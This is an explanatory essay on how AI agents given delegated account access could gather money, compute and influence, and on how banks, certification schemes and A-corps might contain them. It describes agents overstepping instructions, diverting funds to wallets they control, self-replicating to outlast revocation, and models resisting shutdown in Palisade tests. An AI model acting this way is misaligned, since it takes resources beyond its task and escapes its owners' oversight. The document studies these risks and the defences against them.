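# How AI agents could gather money, compute and influence through accounts people give them

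## What people hand over when they give an agent an account

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses a similar definition in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A chatbot, by contrast, answers a question and waits for the next. To build an agent, developers connect a language model to software that lets it use outside tools, such as a browser, an email program or a payment service. The model reads the current state of the task and chooses an action, then the software performs the action and returns the result. This repeats until the task ends or the agent stops to ask something.

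Most tasks worth delegating to an agent require an account, so people give agents access to theirs. Delegated access is an agent's use of a person's or firm's account with the account holder's consent. The person or firm the agent acts for is its principal. An agent whose aims differed from its principal's might be able to buy, sell, apply, ask or hire through the account without breaking in anywhere. It could then obtain money, computing power, more accounts or people's help to use later. Researchers call this resource acquisition. How much an agent could acquire depends first on what its principal has handed over.

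### Six kinds of access

Delegating an account differs from giving it away. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), an economic analysis of who should control agents' use of accounts, defines delegation as access that the owner can withdraw. Under this definition, the agent acts under the owner's identity, not as a new customer, and can do only what the owner has allowed and could already do by hand. The definition describes how delegation should work, and the kinds of access people actually grant meet it to very different degrees.

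| What the owner hands over | What the agent can do | Whose name is on the account | Who can end the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Read mail and, with a further permission, send it | The owner's | The owner or the email provider |
| Cloud account | Rent computers, store data, run programs | That of the person or firm that pays the bill | The owner, by cancelling the agent's keys, or the cloud provider |
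| Shared bank login | Whatever the customer can do online | The customer's | The customer, by changing the password, or the bank |
| Card number or card token | Buy things, up to the limit on the card or token | The cardholder's | The cardholder, the card issuer or the firm that supplied the token |
| Company-held wallet | Hold, receive and pay money under the company's rules | Usually the customer's, even where the agent has its own card | The customer or the company |
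| Self-custodial wallet | Send the contents to any address | Nobody's: control follows the secret key | Nobody, once the agent knows the key |

An inbox exposes much of what else its owner has, although access to it looks like the mildest of these grants. Companies send statements, receipts and security notices there, and Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), for example, makes a working email address a condition of banking online. Muse, the personal assistant that Meta launched in September 2026, can be allowed to read a user's email but not send any, and it asks before it sends a message, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online*. Mail that an agent sends arrives under the owner's name, which is useful to anyone who needs a favour. Zhang and Xu add that the people who write to the owner never agreed to any of this. Their messages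 are in the account too, and they may not be able to tell whether a person or a program wrote the reply.

A cloud account rents out computing power by the hour or the second. Agents that write software often need one, and the owner typically gives them a key, which is a long password for programs and can carry narrow or very broad permissions. This is the most direct way to give an agent resources, because it can obtain computing power without first obtaining money, and the owner gets the bill afterwards. Cancelling the key stops new orders, but machines the agent has already started keep running until someone shuts them down. With nearly any account, revocation, the withdrawal of an agent's access, doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as sending a message or completing a payment.

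An owner who shares a bank login gives the agent their own username and password, so the agent looks exactly like the customer to the bank's systems. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* explains that the agent has all of the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate record of what it did. Banks have long had a better arrangement for human helpers. Under the Wells Fargo agreement, a customer can name a delegate, who gets a separate username and password and either a view-only role or one that allows specified transactions. The customer can ask the bank to remove the delegate without affecting anyone else's access. A customer who has shared a password must change it to cut off the agent, and changing it may break anything else that uses the old one. For agents, the closest equivalent to the view-only role is a read-only connection,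 through a data firm such as Plaid, that shows balances but can't move money.

Two ordinary financial safeguards work differently when an agent uses a customer's account. The first is the know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a financial firm verifies a person's identity before opening an account. The wallet service Link, for example, asks new users for a Social Security number or a driver's licence, according to Samler's *What to know about Link*. An agent with delegated access never faces this check because the customer has already passed it. The second is transaction monitoring, the automated screening of payments for patterns that suggest fraud or money laundering. This continues after the account opens and covers the agent's payments, but they are recorded in the same history as the customer's.

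Cards give an owner more ways to limit what the agent receives. The owner can give the agent the raw card number, which works wherever the card does. Or a wallet such as Link, which belongs to the payments firm Stripe, can supply a token that stands in for the number. Visa and Mastercard provide these tokens, and according to Mint they come with data on what the cardholder wants to buy, the most the cardholder will pay, and whether the agent is trusted. This comes close to a mandate, a signed record of what a principal has authorised an agent to buy or pay. Link can also create a virtual card that works once, for the amount of the purchase, and then charge the cardholder's real card. An agent with the raw number could keep buying things after finishing its task, but it can't do so with a used one-time card. Muse pays with one-time cards from Link, and Meta keeps the user's passwords and payment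 details in storage that the agent cannot read directly, according to The Paypers' *Meta launches Muse AI agent with Stripe link checkout*.

A company-held wallet puts a firm between the agent and the money, and the payments company Wirex has taken the idea furthest. Its agent Navoka, which Wirex (2026) announced on 12 November, has its own international bank account number (IBAN), debit card and wallet for stablecoins, which are crypto tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The user moves money in and sets a spending policy that limits the merchants, the countries, and the amount per payment and per day. Wirex checks each card payment against the policy, which the agent cannot change. A payment outside the policy needs the user's approval to go through. The user can also freeze the card and disconnect any linked assistant. If the user revokes access altogether, Wirex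 wipes the machine the agent runs on.

Wirex's announcement also refers to limits that "the account holder" sets, which suggests that the user legally holds the agent's "own" bank account and the agent only has exclusive use of it. The company does not say who legally owns the money or who holds the wallet's keys. In March, Wirex (2026) launched a service for developers that lets agents create stablecoin cards and open virtual accounts, so an agent can add new accounts as well as spend from existing ones.

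Anyone who has the secret key to a self-custodial wallet can send its contents anywhere, and no company can freeze the wallet itself. An owner who has shown an agent the key cannot take it back, and can only move the money to a new wallet before the agent moves it. Some products for agents therefore don't give the agent the key. The crypto exchange OKX stores it in a sealed-off computing environment, simulates every transaction before carrying it out and blocks those it grades as critical risks, according to MPost's *OKX Launches Agentic Wallet To Enable Autonomous On-Chain Execution For AI Agents*. Because the agent can order transactions but does not hold the key, such a wallet is closer to a company-held one.

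Other firms advertise openness. MoonPay, a crypto payments company, launched its PayBox wallet for ChatGPT and Claude users in July 2026. MoonPay's Prasad told Fortune (2026) that PayBox runs on "open rails" and can be used for everything from a dinner reservation to a DeFi protocol, a financial service that runs as software on a blockchain. (A payment rail is any system that moves money, such as a card network, bank transfers or a blockchain.) Fortune found it unclear how PayBox would handle mistaken or fraudulent purchases.

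### How common financial access is

The best figures are for Muse. On Meta's third-quarter earnings call, Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had used it in its first month and a half, roughly a quarter of them daily. Marketing Brew's *Meta’s Muse is popular, but personal agents still face barriers to adoption* reports that more than 25% had shopped with it and that the average purchase was above $200. If these figures are right, at least two and a half million people have shopped with an agent, though some of them may not have let it buy anything. The figures also come from the company that makes Muse, and they cover the weeks just after launch, when curiosity is highest. Link has more than 300 million users, but that total doesn't show how many use agents, since Samler notes that people can use the wallet without one.

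All this is still small compared with the whole payment system. Payments executives told Mint that agents make few card transactions so far, though they expect the number to grow significantly. Agents seem to act directly inside bank and brokerage accounts even less often. Charles Schwab's chief executive, cited by National Law Review, says the brokerage blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week by agents to move client money. That figure excludes any agents that Schwab mistook for customers.

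Surveys suggest that many Americans use AI agents but few want to give them access to their money. SEON, which sells fraud prevention and so has an interest in the subject, surveyed 2,026 US adults in October 2026. The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents* reports that 68% used an agent at least once a week for a personal task, half disliked the idea of an agent using their card details, and only 15% would share financial information with one. Interest in giving AI full control may also be falling. PYMNTS's *The Money Prompt*, which draws on monthly surveys of US consumers, reports that in July to September 2026, 16% were interested in letting AI manage their money directly, down from 20% a year earlier. Still, 15% of US adults is around 40 million people, and an agent with its own aims would need only some of them to give it access.

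Developers began offering financial tools for AI agents before the public took them up. The UK AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 finance-focused tools published between December 2024 and July 2025. All were servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to outside services. The institute used a language model to sort them into five levels of autonomy, and people checked the results. Tools at the top two levels can execute actions such as transferring assets or placing trades, while lower-level tools mostly read and analyse data. The share of execution tools among new releases rose over the period, most sharply between June and July 2025. The survey is more than a year old. It also counted listings and did not verify publishers' descriptions, so it shows what developers were offering, not how many people connected a real account. Agents with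 their own account number and card are newer and scarcer. Navoka, for example, is open by invitation only.

### Four meanings of "authorised"

Arguments about agents and money often depend on whether an action was authorised, which can involve at least four questions: whether the owner consented to it, whether the institution's terms allow it, whether the law allows it, and whether the task called for it.

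Suppose a woman gives an agent her bank login and tells it to pay a $180 electricity bill. Her checking account holds only $120, so the agent moves $100 from her savings account and pays the bill. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* describes a similar case, in which an agent whose credit card has reached its limit finishes a purchase by drawing on whatever other account has funds.

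She consented to the access and to the payment, and the login opens both accounts. But she gave no instruction about the savings. Perhaps she did not care where the money came from, or perhaps it never occurred to her that the agent would look there. If she had told it to leave the savings alone, she would clearly not have consented to its using them, but the login would still have worked, because a password doesn't enforce the conditions its owner had in mind.

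IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* points out that a bank does not have to permit a tool just because a customer has consented to it. Several large US banks restricted outside agents in October 2026, and Citigroup does not permit them to log in at all. Wells Fargo lets customers use such tools but may treat a tool's requests as if they came directly from the customer, according to the summary of its terms in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026).

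Banks use "authorised" in terms like these to settle who bears a loss, even when the customer didn't want the transaction. The Wells Fargo agreement from May, which predates the clause on AI, already counted a human delegate's transactions as authorised by the customer even if the customer "did not want or intend" them. JPMorgan Chase does not let third parties log in with customers' credentials, yet from January 2027 its terms will treat everything an agent does with such access as authorised by the customer, according to National Law Review. The transfer from savings would then be forbidden but still count as authorised when deciding who bears the loss. A Citigroup spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* was blunter, saying that customers who grant agents access are responsible for what happens through them.

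US law does not yet clearly settle whether the woman's transfer is lawful. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, penalises a person who "exceeds authorized access", a phrase the Supreme Court read narrowly in 2021. But much of the case law concerns automated collection of public data or access after the host has objected, and Zhang and Xu argue that this case law fits poorly where an account holder sends a proxy to do what she could do herself. Liability for the payment is a separate question. National Law Review reports that regulators have indicated the rules on customer authorisation may need clarifying for autonomous software. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is still reworking a rule that would help decide who counts as a consumer's authorised representative.

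Whether the task called for the transfer depends on what her savings were for. The checking account was $60 short, so the agent had to move money to pay the bill in full, but it could have stopped and told her about the shortfall instead. She would probably be glad it didn't bother her if the savings were idle, but justifiably angry if she had set them aside for the rent. Agents do sometimes go beyond their instructions in this well-meaning way, and the bank can't judge such a case because it never saw the instruction.

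People worry about the case where the agent takes the same $100 from her savings but sends it to a wallet that only the agent controls. She gave the agent the same login, and Wells Fargo's terms would still let the bank treat the request as hers, even though she did not want the transfer and the bill did not require it. If she had given the agent a mandate naming the electricity company and the amount, rather than just a shared password, the bank would have had something to compare the payment with.

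## The case that ordinary account access is enough

An owner loses little if an agent moves $100 into a wallet that only the agent controls, but the agent could then use the money to rent a computer, run a copy of itself there, earn more with the copy and rent another. If it got that far, it would keep running after its owner noticed the missing $100 and revoked its access. Each step would use a permitted channel, meaning a way of getting resources that needs no break-in.

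People who think ordinary account access is enough have to explain why an agent would start gathering money, compute and influence, and how it could succeed.

### Why an agent might gather resources

The usual explanation is older than today's language models. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that a system with a harmless goal can still behave harmfully unless its designers take care to prevent it. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) said that even a robot that only plays chess would try to gather space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal. He expected it to break into other machines and steal, but the argument works just as well without theft. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot needs money for chess books and tutors, which it could pay for like anyone else.

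In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the version of the argument that most later writers discuss, under the name instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues for the sake of something else, and a convergent one serves a wide range of final goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's formulation combines the claim that things like money would help with most goals with the claim that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad has no doubt that money would serve many of his own goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

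Thorstad's main target is a much stronger claim, that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity. An agent that keeps some of its owner's money and rents a few servers needs far less ambition, so the case about account access can do without that claim. It still has to get from "useful" to "will pursue", and for that it needs four premises:

1. The agent has a goal that extends beyond the task in hand.
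2. It consistently chooses the actions that it expects to serve that goal best.
3. Extra resources would serve the goal by more than they cost to get.
4. Nothing else the agent values outweighs the gain.

The third premise is the least controversial, but its predictions are limited. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, shows that power, on several definitions, is a convergent goal for an agent that has random goals and always picks the option with the highest expected value. He also proves that we cannot rank many options by power until we know the agent's goals. An agent with a bank login may well have to choose between two such options, taking $100 now and probably losing the account, or leaving the money alone and using the account for years. Tarsney thinks the argument predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which a bank login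 does not offer. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that random desires would bias a rational agent towards leaving less to chance and towards preserving those desires, but Tarsney reports that Gallow does not count power-seeking among the convergent goals.

A trained language model might not meet the other three premises. On its own it is not much of an agent, as Tarsney notes, and it gets its objective from a user and the software around it. If the objective is to pay an electricity bill, it is unclear what goal would remain after the payment. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes agents that had no task. Each settled into building projects, investigating its own methods or philosophising. But they could only manage their memory and write to an operator, so they had little chance to show any interest in money.

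Omohundro defended the second premise by arguing that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose resources without gaining anything, so economic competition and self-improvement push agents towards consistency. Tarsney assumes consistent preferences to prove his results but is sceptical of arguments that optimisation must produce them. A model that learned to predict text and then to complete tasks may not have consistent preferences.

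Thorstad's objection is mainly to the fourth premise. He asked GPT-4o, by then far from the best model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that models don't pursue a badly stated goal regardless of the harm. But the question was easy, and the model only had to answer it. Moving idle savings is much less obviously wrong, and an agent carrying out a task has to notice the problem without being asked about it.

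Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, also looked at whether training makes models more inclined to reason in this way. They tested a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its later training, much of which was reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for answers software could check. At each point they gave the model the same 76 tasks, and another AI model judged whether its answers showed instrumental reasoning, such as a plan to avoid shutdown. The share that did was 25% before reinforcement learning and the training stage just before it, peaked at 46% early in reinforcement learning, and ended at 12%.

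The height of the peak is doubtful because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers there. The fall by the end is better supported, and it is evidence against the idea that more reinforcement learning always strengthens these tendencies. However, none of the benchmark's six categories covers gathering money, and the model only wrote answers. The test therefore provides little evidence about what a much stronger agent would do with a funded account.

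An agent could also get the goal from a person. Someone might tell an agent to make as much money as it can, or to keep itself running, and then lose interest. The agent would then have a lasting goal without any hidden drive, and it could still do things its owner didn't want if the most profitable work turned out to be illegal.

### From a borrowed account to a self-supporting agent

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the remaining steps, starting from a person's instruction of this kind. It describes AI systems that pay for and extend their own operation without human involvement. Qu, Zhao and colleagues assume that the developer sets the top-level goal, such as long-term survival or steady revenue, and that the agent never rewrites it. The paper is therefore evidence about how an agent could pursue a goal it was given, and it doesn't settle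 whether agents might have hidden motives.

They distinguish four levels of independence. At the first, a sponsor supplies the accounts, computers and payment methods, and can stop the agent by revoking its credentials. Agents with delegated access are at this level. At the second, the agent covers its own costs but still depends on a particular host or account. At the third, it can replace lost copies of itself, and at the fourth, it can also revise its methods when conditions change.

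An agent reaches the second level through what Qu and colleagues call the economic loop: it earns money, holds it and spends it on whatever it needs to keep working. For the loop to continue, expected revenue over some period must at least equal operating costs:

E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

An agent pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones, so it can finish a job and still lose money on it. Qu and colleagues cite one model developer's figure of roughly a dollar an hour to run an agent, or about $168 a week if it runs nonstop. They concede there is limited evidence that agents can support themselves for long.

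Delegated access makes it easier for an agent to get started, because it can spend its owner's money before it earns any. A card with a $500 limit would cover about three weeks of running costs at a dollar an hour. The agent has no legal identity of its own, but it can also rely on its owner's standing with a bank or cloud provider.

Qu and colleagues think cryptocurrency matters because an agent can use its owner's accounts only until the owner withdraws access. An agent is not a natural person, so it would struggle to open a bank account in its own name. It could use a self-custodial crypto wallet with just the secret key, without verifying its identity. Some companies that sell cloud computing or access to language models already accept crypto. An agent could therefore receive payments, save money and buy what it needs without a bank, although companies can freeze some of the tokens it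 might hold.

The replication loop begins when the agent has more money than it needs to keep running. It rents another machine, copies over its code, settings, memory and keys, and starts a second agent that can also earn money and copy itself. The agent doesn't need to steal a model, because most agents reach their language model over the internet and a copy can pay for the same service. The copy then depends on the company that provides the service. An agent built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, could avoid that dependence by renting a machine powerful enough to run the model.

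Once there are several copies, closing one no longer ends the whole group, which Qu and colleagues call a lineage. They say it persists when new working copies appear faster than others shut them down:

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

If a lineage starts three copies a week and loses two, it grows by one copy a week. This condition assumes a steady rate of takedowns, but copies that share a payment method, a supplier or a recognisable pattern of behaviour could all be taken down on the same day. Takedowns also raise costs because the agent loses what it has already paid for the machine, so trouble with the replication test can cause a lineage to fail the economic test.

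How the copies pay for things matters for the same reason. Qu and colleagues compare copies that each have their own wallet with copies that share a wallet that their developer can empty. An owner's card works much like the shared wallet, because the owner can cancel it and cut off funding for every copy that depends on it. To stay funded after the owner cancels the card, the agent must first move money or income somewhere the owner cannot reach.

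In a third loop, adaptation, the agent watches its results, tests changes to its methods and undoes those that fail. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that this is still unreliable, because an agent's attempts to improve itself can damage abilities it already had. They also warn that small errors build up over long jobs.

Some of the steps need little intelligence. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes ordinary software that pays for "child" servers in Bitcoin. Each server has a caution setting, which it passes on with small random changes. The designers keep this setting within fixed limits because a server with too little caution would create children too aggressively, and one with too much would leave its money unspent. But the designers also chose the system's goal, supplier and payment method, and an agent acting against its owner would have to arrange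 these itself.

Features that look harmless separately may be dangerous in combination. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) presents an agent with a cryptographic identity on a public blockchain and considers several ways to extend it. If the agent earned money and controlled its own spending, its funder could no longer stop it by withholding money. If it could also reproduce, and its operator no longer held its secret key, no single operator could halt it. The paper therefore treats giving people a way to vote to pause the agent as a prerequisite for letting it earn and replicate.

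### The IC3 review of "unstoppable" agents

Cryptocurrency researchers have taken up the same concern. In June 2026 the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a multi-university research group, released *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey by 25 authors from universities and crypto companies. The University of Bern (2026), where two of them work, described it as a guide for future research. In a short passage, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) discuss what they call unstoppable autonomous agents, which nobody can shut down and which may also have crypto wallets, social media accounts and other tools. Someone might release one deliberately, or an agent that provides an ordinary service might escape its restricted environment and replicate. This definition is stricter than Qu and colleagues' idea of persistence, which only requires that the agent be difficult in practice for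 any one party to stop.

Allen and colleagues say the necessary abilities are emerging quickly. They cite an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that the length of task agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs that the pace is increasing. They also cite research in which existing models copied themselves on the same machine. Finally, they argue from instrumental convergence that even an agent with a benign purpose might seek resources and try to preserve itself.

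But Allen and colleagues do not report that an unstoppable agent exists. They say that replication onto outside infrastructure "remains out of reach", because models can do many of the steps, such as starting cloud machines, but not the whole sequence. A month before their survey came out, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reported replication by breaking into machines, so the survey's statement holds at most for replication through permitted channels. Allen and colleagues single out identity verification as an obstacle. Delegated access could help an agent avoid it, because an agent on its owner's cloud account skips the check. But the agent would face a check if it tried to open an account that its owner could not close.

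The survey also rejects the idea that a crypto wallet makes an agent independent. A wallet lets an agent pay without asking a person each time, but an ordinary financial service can allow that too. The agent still runs on a computer, and whoever operates that computer can switch it off. The survey's account therefore rules out the simplest version of the case, in which money alone puts an agent beyond control, because the agent would also need to be able to replace the computers it runs on.

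Allen and colleagues suggest spending caps, limits on how often an agent can transact, and circuit breakers that suspend its permissions when it spends unusually fast or departs from its declared behaviour. They argue that a bad reputation comes too late to prevent harm, and that on a decentralised network no operator can suspend the agent or reverse a payment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests similar limits for organisations that deploy agents, including caps on the number of copies and on total spending. Such limits are most useful before an agent has resources elsewhere. Allen and colleagues list detecting and shutting down agents that already have such resources as an open research question. They are also unsure whom the law could reach if no human directs an agent's transactions.

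Several of the survey's authors work for crypto companies, and industry partners help fund IC3. This gives them a reason to favour safeguards built on blockchains, but little reason to exaggerate the danger of giving agents crypto.

### What would count against the view

Some of Qu and colleagues' answers to objections are hard to test. For example, they say that control by cloud providers and governments would affect how common self-sovereign agents are but would not rule them out. No number of failed attempts could disprove a claim that such an agent will exist somewhere, someday. The view is easier to test when stated as claims about what agents do, how often and for how long.

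| What the view needs | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| An agent can pay for a machine and start a working copy without human help | Stronger models keep failing at the same step, such as identity verification |
| Its income covers all its costs, including failed attempts | Trials that count every cost usually end in a loss |
| Some agents take resources that their task did not call for | Over many long tasks, agents leave spare money alone even when it would help them |
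| Owners, banks and cloud providers notice too late | They usually stop the agent before it has built up anything of its own |
| The agent keeps its money and machines after its owner revokes access | Freezes and shutdowns usually leave it with too little to continue |

The third claim could be true even if almost all agents behave well. If one in 100,000 of Muse's roughly 10 million early users had an agent that took money for itself, there would be about 100 such agents. Qu and colleagues argue that even a few agents that support and copy themselves and are hard to shut down could have an outsized impact, as early malware did. In the essay *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and command more resources.

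Each of those 100 agents would still have to earn enough, escape notice and keep its gains. They would tend to succeed or fail together, because agents built on the same model share its skills and weaknesses. If one could not pass an identity check, the others probably could not either, but a method that worked for one might work for many.

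## The case that institutions can contain it, by exclusion or by accountable accounts

An agent would start out using accounts that belong to somebody else. A customer holds the bank account, a person or firm pays for the cloud account, and the agent can use them only because the owner lets it. Zhang and Xu call the agent's authority derivative, meaning that it comes entirely from the account holder and the agent has no claim of its own against the bank or platform. People who think institutions can contain a misbehaving agent conclude that either the owner or the firm that runs the account can cut off the agent's access.

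If an agent moves $100 from its owner's savings to a wallet only the agent controls, the savings account has a named holder who can complain. The bank can freeze the account, and it has a record of the amount, time and destination. If the agent rents a server on its owner's cloud account, the provider knows which customer to bill and which machine to switch off. An agent that wanted to build up anything substantial would have to do such things many times, each time leaving evidence with a firm able to act on it. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl argue that technical and commercial infrastructure already constrains much of the bad behaviour people fear from agents. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, cite that view but think the law needs new tools.

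The argument is strong for resources that stay in accounts like these, but weaker for resources that leave. The bank's record shows that $100 went to a wallet, but the bank can't freeze the wallet. If the agent logged in with the customer's password, the bank also can't tell from the record whether the agent or the customer made the transfer. Some people would therefore stop outside agents from sending money. Others would let agents pay for things if everyone who deals with an agent can find out who is responsible for it.

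### Keeping agents away from money

The simplest form of exclusion lets an outside agent view an account but not move money out of it. Several large US banks adopted rules like this in October 2026. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, called outside agents "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan", according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*.

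A bank can apply an exclusion rule without knowing what the customer wanted, which is a great advantage because the bank never sees the customer's instruction. To admit good agents and stop bad ones, a bank would have to tell them apart, and TechRadar's *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* reports that banks struggle to distinguish customers, legitimate agents and rogue ones. With exclusion, the bank still has to recognise that software is at work, but it doesn't have to judge whether the software is legitimate.

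Exclusion can also prevent losses. A fault in one popular agent could produce thousands of wrong payments in a day, and the agent's maker might not be able to repay the money. In 2019, Bloomberg's *JPMorgan's Clampdown on Data Puts Silicon Valley Apps on Alert* reported that banks feared a hacked budgeting app would be liable for customers' losses but unable to cover them.

Customers may lose less than it seems if banks restrict what agents can do. Bank of America's chief executive wants a human to authorise money leaving an account, IBTimes UK reports. An agent could still prepare the payment. The brokerage Charles Schwab is developing connections that would let outside AI tools read balances and do research, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. Under this kind of arrangement, the woman whose checking account was $60 short of her electricity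 bill would get a message proposing a transfer from savings. If the agent tried to send the money to its own wallet, she would get a message showing a destination she didn't recognise. But this protects her only if she reads what she approves, and she may stop reading if the agent asks her twenty times a day.

Critics say exclusion drives people to share their passwords, a complaint older than today's agents. Bloomberg described a start-up, Cushion, whose software logged into customers' bank accounts and disputed fees, winning almost $1 million in refunds. A large bank threatened to block it and urged its founder, Paul Kesserwani, to go through an approved middleman. He feared this would stop Cushion from disputing fees, and said a bank with millions of customers "can't police the internet".

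Banks reply that they offer a safer route, the read-only connection. That works for customers who want budgeting advice, but not for those who want an agent to pay bills, because the connection doesn't allow payments and sharing a password might. Customers who want agents to move money are therefore still the most tempted to share their passwords. Making them bear any losses may deter some of them.

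Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026) describes investors' concern that agents will move customers' savings from accounts that pay little interest to accounts that pay more. JPMorgan is testing its own tool to move customers' cash to earn more. This commercial motive doesn't make the safety argument wrong. The bank says it is committed to secure connections for agents, but it has set no timetable. Its 2025 dispute with the data firm Plaid ended in a paid access agreement, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents*. Blocking agents may turn out to be a step in negotiating the terms on which banks let them in.

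The banks' rule has a larger gap if the aim is to stop agents from acquiring resources. It covers only bank accounts, and an agent with a card number or a cloud key doesn't need one. Some shops have also begun to exclude agents. PYMNTS reports that Amazon blocked Muse from its marketplace in September. Exclusion could contain an agent only if cloud providers and card issuers did much the same, and no company can impose the rule on a self-custodial wallet.

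### Admitting agents on terms

Companies long ago solved a version of this problem for human staff. An employee who pays suppliers from the company's account does so under a mandate, with set limits, a second person's approval and a record of who authorised what. Theo Wasserberg of the fintech firm Embat, quoted in ABC Money's *Dimon says JPMorgan will not let outside AI agents into customer accounts* (2026), argues that agents should have a digital equivalent instead of "open-ended credentials". He expects access to start narrow and widen as trust grows. The comparison is sound, though Embat would presumably benefit from such a system. If people are going to use agents for payments anyway, an agent with a small account of its own and a spending policy can do less damage than one with its owner's password. Its payments are also easier to monitor because they aren't mixed with the owner's.

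Zhang and Xu argue that the bank or platform shouldn't have the only say. They propose a delegation right, which would belong to the account holder and not to the agent. If a customer may do something in her account by hand, she could choose an agent to do it for her, subject to conditions. They use an economic model to compare three ways of allocating control:

- **Platform control.** The platform can refuse any agent. Users and agent makers then invest too little, because the platform could shut them out after they have spent money adapting to it.
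- **User control.** The account holder can bring in any agent. Makers invest more, but they spend too little on safety because other people bear part of the harm.
- **Certified delegation.** The platform cannot refuse a certified agent merely because it is software, but it can refuse an uncertified one and suspend a certified one that breaks the rules.

Zhang and Xu favour task-specific certification. Permission to compare products wouldn't include permission to pay for them, and an irreversible transfer would need separate confirmation. Revocation would have to cancel the agent's credentials and stop actions already under way. The agent's maker would keep logs and answer for anything the agent did outside its permissions, while the platform would answer for arbitrary refusals. Zhang and Xu see a stronger case for independent certifiers under public oversight where a platform competes with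 agent makers, as JPMorgan may with its cash-moving tool.

In Zhang and Xu's simulations, certification helps mainly by leading makers to build better agents. In the shopping example, it raises makers' investment from 47% of the ideal level to 94%. The extra investment contributes $3.73 billion a year to the simulated gains, and the direct reduction in risk contributes $0.05 billion. Zhang and Xu chose the inputs for illustration, so the dollar figures aren't real-world estimates. The risk in the model comes from makers who skimp on safety. If an agent instead behaved well only until it was certified, the logs and the power to suspend it would matter more than the initial test.

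### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues open with a story about what happens after something goes wrong. An AI assistant offers to speed up its user's home internet, and the user accepts. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Every AI system involved denies responsibility or no longer exists.

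They say the law needs two kinds of identity to deal with this. Thin identity links each AI action to a human who can be held accountable for it, much as a know-your-customer check links a bank account to a person. Thick identity divides AI systems into lasting units, each with coherent goals, so that a penalty reaches whatever made the decision.

Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity isn't enough, because a careful owner often can't predict or prevent what an agent does. They compare relying on it to a legal system in which Walmart could be liable for an employee's murderous rampage but the employee could not. A penalty also has to fall on the right party. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins, and everyone blames Anna for whatever Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. If the twins are content so long as either of them succeeds, Anna will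 happily take the blame and give Betty her savings. Copies of an AI agent might resemble the twins in either case. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which some models resisted shutdown more when told that the computer held the only copy of them, which suggests that the existence of other copies mattered to those models.

Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that AI systems run and humans own. The owners must disclose who they are. The company can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owner gives one AI, the manager, a secret digital key that controls the company, and the manager can issue more limited permissions, called tokens, to other agents. A token might let an agent inspect network settings or spend up to $100. Anyone dealing with an agent checks its token against a public registry, so a purchase above the agent's limit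 fails. If something goes wrong, investigators can trace the token to the company and its owner. The company can't argue that an agent exceeded its authority, because the law treats whatever an agent does with the company's token as the company's own act.

So far this provides thin identity. Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to follow from their resource constraint thesis. An agent needs resources to achieve any goal, and it needs computing power to run at all. If AI systems can hold money and rent computers only through A-corps, a manager that gives broad permissions to an agent with different goals may lose everything it needs, so it has reason to delegate cautiously and audit the agents it uses. A-corps with careless managers run out of money and disappear. Those that survive should behave like single agents with consistent goals, and fines should deter them as they deter ordinary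 companies. This approach doesn't require anyone to look inside the models or decide how many there are.

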